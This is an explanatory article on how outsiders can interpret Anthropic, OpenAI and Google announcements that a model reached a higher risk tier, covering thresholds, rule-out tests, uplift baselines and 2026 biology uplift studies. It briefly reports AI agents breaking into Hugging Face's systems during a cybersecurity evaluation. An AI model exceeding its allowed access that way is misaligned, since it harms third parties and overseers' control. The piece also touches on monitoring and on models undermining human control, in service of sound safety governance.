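# How outside organizations should read AI developers' announcements that a model has reached a higher risk tier

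## What risk tiers are and what a developer says when it announces one

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models publish a safety framework, a policy that says which safeguards the company must have at each level of dangerous capability. These levels are called risk tiers. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced several times that a model had reached, or might have reached, a higher tier. The announcements have concerned biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

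Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an early announcement of this kind on May 22, 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the tier below. Anthropic recorded both decisions in the models' system card, the technical document a developer publishes with a release. ASL-3 consists of measures that make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and measures that make it harder to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic had added a filter and limited outbound traffic to prevent theft of the full weights.

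It was less clear what Anthropic had found out about the model. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model had not needed ASL-3, and that it had prepared the protections because upcoming models "face an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". It called the step "precautionary and provisional", since it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed them. A foundation that funds biosecurity work, or an official in a health ministry, could not do much with that without knowing whether Anthropic had shown that a model on public sale could help somebody make a weapon and, if it had not, whether there was any reason to change plans.

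### If-then commitments

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, specific safeguards will be working before the company takes the next step. That step is usually public release, but for the most dangerous abilities it is further training. People who disagree about whether or when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree on what a company should do if they arrive. If-then commitments also let developers avoid applying expensive safeguards to weaker models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own framework that December. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) gives the aim as risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

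To keep such a promise, a developer has to notice early that a model is approaching a threshold, because safeguards take time to build and models improve between rounds of tests. Developers therefore leave a margin, and an early version of Anthropic's policy called for one large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict margins with confidence. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. A developer that follows its own policy carefully will therefore sometimes raise a model's tier before the model can do what the threshold describes.

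### The tiers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Strictly, ASL-3 is the name of a set of safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds describes the abilities that oblige Anthropic to apply them, and Anthropic's more recent statements refer to those thresholds directly. Two of the thresholds cover weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model at CB-1 as one that "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A model at CB-2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic also has thresholds for AI research and development. It has reworded several of its thresholds since 2025, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated versions of those for novel weapons and automated AI research.

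OpenAI uses two tiers, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High ability significantly increases the risk of such harm by an existing route, while a Critical ability opens an unprecedented one. In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human involvement.

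OpenAI's duties also differ between the two tiers. It must have security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards against misuse before it deploys one. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model, and the framework provides for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

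Some of the definitions can be met in more than one way. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. An outsider who sees only the rating can't tell which of these OpenAI has in mind, and a defender would prepare differently for each.

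Google's equivalent of a threshold is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path if nobody took precautions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines one CCL, "CBRN uplift level 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), as giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer study and a response plan. If Google then judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

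Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, said that it had refined its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. An April 2026 note on the same page added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm. The definition of one of these levels includes uncertainty. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness and ability to get around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

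The companies' tiers do not match. On AI research, OpenAI's High describes an effect on its own staff equivalent to giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google's first CCL in the same area describes a model that the company has already used to accelerate AI development, with progress speeding up substantially against historical rates. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore honestly report different things.

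### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. The measured uplift therefore depends on which resources the developer includes in that baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares against a world without generative AI.

Suppose, for example, that 2 novices in 100 could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 with AI models already on sale, and 11 in 100 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 9 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 1 point over the models already on sale. Its developer might well place it in a higher tier because of the 9-point uplift, and that designation would be correct even though the release would have changed very little.

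Both companies consider rival models after they assign the tier. OpenAI's reviewers look at comparable models from other developers when they judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and Google does much the same when it decides how much remaining risk to accept. The tier itself is based on a comparison with the past, so an outsider who wants to know what changed this month needs a different comparison, and the announcement may not contain the figures for it.

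### Who makes a designation

A designation is the developer's decision to place a model in a tier. OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Every model its framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or work by outside evaluators. The group weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so the scores alone do not determine the designation.

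The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names) decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject its advice or act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Google leaves the decision to accept risk to what it calls the appropriate governance function, and brings in external experts as needed. Anthropic likewise uses the phrase "our determination" in its log when it places a model above or below a threshold.

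Outsiders supply evidence at several points, but at all three companies the people who assign the model to a tier work for, or answer to, the firm that wants to sell it. Legislation has not so far moved that decision outside the companies. OpenAI's (2026) document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

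### A switch and a statement

A designation triggers immediate changes inside the company. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and applied monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but that pause can't be attributed to the designation alone, because it followed an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity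 evaluation.

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). This second announcement made only a modest difference to OpenAI's controls, because the company had already tightened them in August, when its tests could not rule out that the model might meet the threshold. The difference is much larger for outside organizations, because only the September announcement is a finding about the model itself rather than about the limits of OpenAI's tests.

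Developers created risk tiers mainly to decide when to turn on safeguards. A safeguard is either on or off, so a model either reaches a tier or doesn't, and OpenAI's and Google's frameworks pair each threshold with the protections it requires. An outsider would rather have a probability, a comparison with other models, and an estimate of how many people could now do what they couldn't do before. The developers' commitments to publish are also looser than their commitments to add protections. OpenAI commits to releasing its test results and reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. More narrowly, Google aims to inform government authorities when a model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

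A tier describes what the underlying model can do, not how the product on sale behaves. OpenAI runs its capability tests on versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. It released Astra on September 3, two days after the firmer designation, with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the accompanying protections. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one underlying model under two names. Fable is for everybody and has safeguards, while Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

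### Announcements since May 2025

OpenAI published its latest designations on November 17 in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). They include a High rating for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported the next day. The table lists them with earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, including one denial. It covers only those two companies, so it doesn't show whether Google, Meta or xAI have made their own designations.

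| Date | Developer | Model | Domain | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Released "under the AI Safety Level 3 Standard" |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Upcoming models | Biology | Models "approached the high capability threshold" (OpenAI's description in August 2026) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First model at High in this domain | Cybersecurity | "treated as High capability" (OpenAI's description in September 2026) |
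| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research | "does not cross this threshold", though ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Cybersecurity | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Cybersecurity | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Chemical and biological weapons | "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |
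| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, at release | Cybersecurity | "our first model to reach the Critical level" |
| November 17, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | All three OpenAI categories | Both "at Critical for cybersecurity"; both High in biology and chemistry; only Astra "at High for AI self-improvement" (EconoTimes' wording) |

Developers' announcements differ more in their verbs than in the tiers they name. "Treated as" and "cannot rule out" mark a precautionary designation, which a developer makes because it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. "Meets" marks a demonstrated designation, which rests on tests in which the model did what the threshold describes. "We judge" falls somewhere between the two, and Anthropic added that it held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 with some uncertainty. A headline that a model has "hit" a tier leaves out which kind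 of designation the developer made.

A label can also stop distinguishing one model from another. In August 2026 OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and Astra was the exception. By November GPT-6.2 Sol, the lower-rated of the two new models, was also at Critical.

Four kinds of reader have to decide whether to act on these announcements. A program officer at a foundation may be considering whether to move part of next year's budget into defenses against engineered pathogens. A research group that builds tests of dangerous abilities has to choose between refining its current test and starting a slower, more expensive trial with human participants. A government may have to decide whether to insist on testing the model itself before release. A hospital's security team has to decide whether to install software fixes within days instead of weeks, and it has the least time to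 think. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first statement about the model.

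## Precautionary designations: what "we cannot rule it out" asserts

A precautionary designation means that the developer has not shown that the model falls short of the threshold by the margin its policy requires, though it has not found the dangerous ability in the model either. This is a weaker claim than saying the model "has reached" the higher tier, which reports a finding about the model.

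"Is approaching" is a forecast, and it may concern models that are not yet fully trained. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach High, while o3, a reasoning model it had already released, remained below that level. "Is treated as" describes only what the developer does about safeguards. A company might treat a model as High because tests revealed the ability, because the tests were inconclusive, or because it wants practice with the safeguards before it needs them. An outsider has to look for the reason given alongside the phrase.

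### How a rule-out test works

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities are rule-out tests. The tester picks a task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, and sets the score such a model would reach. A model that scores lower probably lacks the ability, but one that scores higher may still lack it, because the task may require only part of what the ability does.

Suppose that 10 models out of 100 have a dangerous ability, and that all 10 pass a rule-out test, along with 60 of the other 90. A model that fails the test therefore lacks the ability, but passing raises the chance that a model has it only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 7.

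A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has the ability. It requires consistent, reliable performance on realistic tasks, and typically a trial with human participants, which makes it much harder to run. Developers therefore have far fewer rule-in tests than rule-out tests. As models improve, they pass more of the rule-out tests, and a test the model passes can no longer rule the ability out. The developer may then be unable to establish whether the model has the ability. One set of virology questions with images had already stopped working as a rule-out test before Claude Opus 4. Human experts averaged 22.1% on it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, had scored higher.

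A model's failure on a test shows that it lacks a dangerous capability only if the testers elicited its best performance. OpenAI cautions in its system cards that its results are a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might improve them. In a small example from Anthropic's testing of Opus 4, the ordinary versions of its models scored higher on one virology task than the versions without safety training that it had prepared for testing. The possibility of underestimating a model is one reason developers want a margin between the measured score and the threshold.

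### From the policy to the announcement

The reasoning that leads to a precautionary designation is short. For Opus 4 it went as follows:

1. Under its policy, Anthropic must apply the ASL-3 safeguards if a model has reached the capability threshold, or if Anthropic has not shown that the model is sufficiently far below it.
2. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.
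3. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards and announced that it had.

Nowhere in these steps does anyone find that Opus 4 can help a person make a weapon. Anthropic was reporting a failed exclusion.

The rule in step 1 is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which had taken effect eight days before the announcement. Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold unless improvements made after training are surprisingly large. This standard is demanding because it covers ordinary improvements as well as the current model. If Anthropic cannot meet it, the company will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so uncertainty is enough to trigger the safeguards.

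The policy also allows a designation that neither condition requires. Anthropic noted that it may deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs. After the launch of Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly because it expected to improve them through use. Opus 4 might well have been released under ASL-3 with somewhat lower scores, so the activation alone is weak evidence about the model. Anthropic's separate statement that it could not rule out the ability, and the scores behind that statement, are better evidence.

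Step 2 is harder to interpret, because a developer can fail to clear a model for different reasons. The model may be close to the threshold, the tests may be too imprecise, or there may not have been enough time. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. If that is right, failing to clear a model is some evidence that it is capable, since a developer seldom struggles to clear a weak one. Anthropic's tests were also precise enough to rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the need for ASL-4, the next tier up, for both Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

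### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

The CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against the tools available in 2023. Almost all the published evidence concerns biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish those results.

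The test closest to the threshold was a planning trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Uplift, the ratio of a group's score to the internet group's, was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7's uplift in the previous round was 1.53 when regraded on the new rubric.

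The table sets the planning trial beside the other biology tests that Anthropic used for this threshold.

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk at 2.8× or less; significant additional risk at 5× or more | 2.53× | 1.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.5; ruled in above 0.8 | 0.83 | Substantially lower |
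| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 0.5; ruled in above 0.8 | 0.72 | Substantially lower |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 18 of 33 |
| Laboratory biology questions, four sets | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Lower than Opus 4 on three |
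| DNA design that also evades screening | Both parts, for at least one pathogen | Never both | Never both |

In the planning trial, Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 threshold, so it counted as safe under the published rule. Anthropic still called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That seems reasonable given the size of the trial. The averages for the internet group and the Opus 4 group each had a stated spread of 13 percentage points. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been exactly at the threshold.

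In that trial, the internet group scored 25%, so even if every participant in the Opus 4 group had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 4 times, short of the upper threshold of 5 that Anthropic had set. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because the difference could have been at most 0.75. The trial could therefore have ruled out the higher risk tier for Opus 4, but it could hardly have shown that the model belonged there.

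Opus 4 did cross a rule-in line on another test, scoring 0.83 on the first long virology task. In these tasks, the model works as an agent to design the workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic said the scores raised its level of concern but did not treat them as decisive. The improvement over earlier models came mainly from the sequence-design part of the task, and the task covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two tasks, within the middle range that Anthropic had marked as needing additional evaluation, and Anthropic still cleared it. Anthropic evidently weighed the tests together rather than letting any single score decide the tier.

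Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on factual questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic put little trust in that comparison because the human graders' marks varied. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and judged that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon. But they found that both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Every participant in the planning trial also had at least one critical failure.

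An outsider could fairly conclude from this evidence that Opus 4 helped novices write much better plans than the internet alone did, and better ones than Sonnet 3.7 had. The evidence does not show that those novices could make a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in such a test translates into the real world, and that its estimates depended on a probabilistic model. Testing whether better plans lead to successful laboratory work required a different kind of trial, and results from one arrived in 2026.

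Perrigo's article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID and that the company's modeling suggested "this might be possible". A few paragraphs later, Kaplan added: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". The two remarks are consistent, but a reader who stopped after the first would think Anthropic had found that the model could help someone make such a virus.

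### Whether Anthropic settled the question

Anthropic said it would continue to evaluate Opus 4, and it reserved the option to remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a final answer for Opus 4. By August 2025 it was focusing on the next tier. The biology results in its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for a modest update of the same model, begin with tests to rule out ASL-4, followed by some additional automated ASL-3 tests. Anthropic has since been firmer about stronger models. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives the result for known weapons as "Threshold Likely Crossed", and the September 2026 judgment on Mythos 5.1 went in the same direction. Those judgments concern different models, and Anthropic had reworded the threshold by then.

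The verdict may be missing because, once the safeguards are running, a developer gains little by spending months on the status of a model that it will soon replace. The answer would matter to Anthropic mainly if it wanted to remove the safeguards. It would matter more to a health ministry, which has no way to obtain it. The difficulty extended beyond Opus 4. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it listed continuing trouble determining when models cross thresholds among the results of the first two and a half years, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

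### OpenAI's label changed more than the scores

OpenAI made its first High designation in biology on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can research questions online, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company decided to treat the launch as High although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier OpenAI had described o3 as below High, so an outsider who followed only the labels would have thought that something important had happened in between.

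OpenAI's own tests show rather little. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human baseline of 40%. ChatGPT agent scored highest of the models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. On questions about the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the experts' consensus.

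SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, judged ChatGPT agent to be at roughly o3's level on most tasks, but better on those that depend on finding and combining many sources. It thought this gave the model some new capabilities that a malicious user would find particularly useful. On ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, ChatGPT agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so the result shows that ChatGPT agent could answer some new ones but exaggerates how much better it was overall. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 did.

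Seven biology experts also tried a version of the system that did not refuse requests. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, whereas the High threshold concerns novices. The system still got details wrong, which could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

OpenAI said it changed the label anyway because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of minor improvements can together take a model across a threshold. This is a sensible way to run safeguards, because a company that waits for a single alarming step may pass the threshold without noticing. But on this reasoning, the announcement date is when OpenAI decided to stop waiting. Much of the ability that worried it was already present in o3, which had been available for months.

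ChatGPT agent's skill at research, which ordinary question sets may miss, might justify the July change but not the one that followed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same designation. SecureBio compared GPT-5 with o3 more systematically, running each question set ten times. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the virology test against 42.0% for o3, 53.7% against 58.3% on questions about human pathogens, and 47.6% against 44.1% on the hardest biology questions. In a long exercise in designing genetic constructs, the versions that did not refuse scored 0.825 and 0.830. On OpenAI's own questions about laboratory know-how, o3 remained the best model.

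OpenAI still placed GPT-5 "on the cusp" and repeated that it lacked definitive evidence. It said it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". That reason concerns the company's preparations and would apply equally to a model that turned out to be well below the threshold. The GPT-5 designation therefore gave a biosecurity funder who had already taken o3 into account almost no reason to revise an estimate of what novices could do. The announcement was more informative about what OpenAI expected next and about the protections on its products.

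### Google's alert thresholds

Google can report that a model has reached an alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL) above it. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025), Google DeepMind judged that the model had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and at certain stages, to be at the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL, and added safeguards in the meantime. This was in substance a precautionary designation much like Anthropic's, although a reader who saw only the words "alert threshold" might take it for a forecast.

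Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that by November, further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not meet the CCL. Google said that it had earlier been unable to rule the level out. A precautionary designation can therefore turn out to have been unnecessary, and an outsider who had committed money in August on the assumption that Google had found the ability would have been wrong.

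Google had also changed its framework between the two documents. In August, the CCL was defined as giving a low-resourced actor significant help that substantially increased the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The September definition is based instead on the additional harm expected in the real world. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold in this domain, although it beat Deep Think on one set of laboratory biology questions and showed no significant change on the virology test. Google kept precautionary safeguards in place. Part of the difference between the two statuses came from the change in definition, so the statuses alone do not show that Google's models were becoming less dangerous.

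Google's cybersecurity status stayed the same while its models improved a great deal. In August, Deep Think was at the alert threshold and solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's benchmark of key skills. In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, and Google again reported that the model had met the alert threshold but not the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in a harder second version, which helps explain why Google did not report that it had reached the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives the same status for a later model. OpenAI, by contrast, had changed its biology label when the scores had hardly changed.

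### Two identical models with different labels

Google states that its decisions include a safety margin to account for the limits of its threat models and tests. Every developer that makes precautionary designations needs such a margin, and the label depends as much on the margin's size as on the model.

Two hypothetical developers, North and South, train identical models. They agree that serious danger begins when a model makes novices 4 times as successful at some harmful task. They run the same trial, and both find that the model makes novices 2.5 times as successful. North trusts its trial and clears any model that measures below 3. South worries about small samples and improvements after release, so it clears only models that measure below 2. North reports that its model is under the threshold. South announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, and newspapers write about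 South's model.

The next year North releases a more capable model that measures 2.9, and again clears it. South releases a cheaper one that measures 2.1, and designates it. An outsider's list of designated models now includes both of South's and neither of North's, although North's new model is the most capable of the four. Neither company has lied or broken its policy. The statements would be useful if the outsider knew where each company draws its line, since South's announcement would then mean an uplift of at least 2 and North's clearance would mean one below 3.

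Real developers publish only some of these thresholds, and they don't always follow the ones they publish. Anthropic's threshold for the planning trial was 2.8, and Opus 4's result was 2.53. An outsider who knew both numbers and applied the rule as written would have expected that trial to clear the model.

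## What later evidence showed about the biology designations

The biology designations of 2025 were based on written plans, question sets and expert opinion. None of these directly measures whether a person with little training gets further in a real laboratory with an AI model than without one, which is most of what an outsider would need to know to judge whether the designations were early warnings or false alarms. Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices who had AI models from mid-2025, one in a laboratory and the other at a computer, and their results differ sharply.

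### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial between June 26 and August 22, 2025, starting five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, participants could use a fully equipped laboratory in four-hour sessions, five days a week. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use.

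The five tasks together modeled the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. Three were core tasks, because someone who fails any one of them cannot produce a virus. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of three funders, none of which had authority over the design.

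From the first day of the trial, the AI group could use Opus 4, the model Anthropic had designated, along with Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5, which OpenAI was treating as High in biology, became available for the last two weeks. The versions in the trial ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Participants chose freely among the models, and the Claude models together produced only about a quarter of the text. The results therefore describe mid-2025 models as a group, and nobody can extract a separate figure for Opus 4.

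The table gives the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* For the main measure, it uses the more exact figures from the paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (preliminary) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
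| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about three times in four.

The AI group did tend to get further. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The gap in that task narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it met the standard among the 128 people who attended almost every session. In that group, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. This result needs some caution because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

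After seeing the data, the team also pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gave a modest benefit, though the data are also compatible with no benefit, and probably not with a threefold one. The uplift of 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial compared marks for written plans, not success in the laboratory, but the laboratory result is a reason not to treat a better plan as an equally large step toward a weapon.

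### Most forecasters had expected more

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

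The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters' were the most accurate, with medians of 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to double the success rate. These differences are noisy because each category had so few people.

The forecasts are relevant to whether Anthropic was reasonable in May 2025. Well-informed people outside the company, most of whom weren't selling a model, also thought that AI would help novices a good deal. A developer that shared their view and had no laboratory data could hardly have ruled out that its model had this ability. Even if the trial shows that the worry was exaggerated, that doesn't mean Anthropic should have known this at the time.

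Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The result had surprised nearly everybody, but most did not lower their estimates, perhaps because an outbreak depends on more than the skill of novices.

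### Novices at a computer

The results for tasks done at a computer were much more striking. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, each under one of the two conditions.

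AI raised the novices' overall accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with AI to the odds without it. The improvement was large by either measure and unlikely to be due to chance.

Novices with AI scored 27.7% on a demanding virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which Anthropic released halfway through the study, so these results, too, are not specifically about the designated model.

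It is less clear how much the novices themselves had gained. On most of the test sets that allowed the comparison, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models. A novice could get credit for copying a model's good answer without understanding it or being able to act on it.

AI failed to help on only one test set, a long virology design exercise, where novices with AI averaged 0.534 and those without it averaged 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by helping them find the right source, and it helps less once they have it.

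*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The studies' results fit this conclusion, but there are two explanations for the difference, and they have opposite implications for newer models.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

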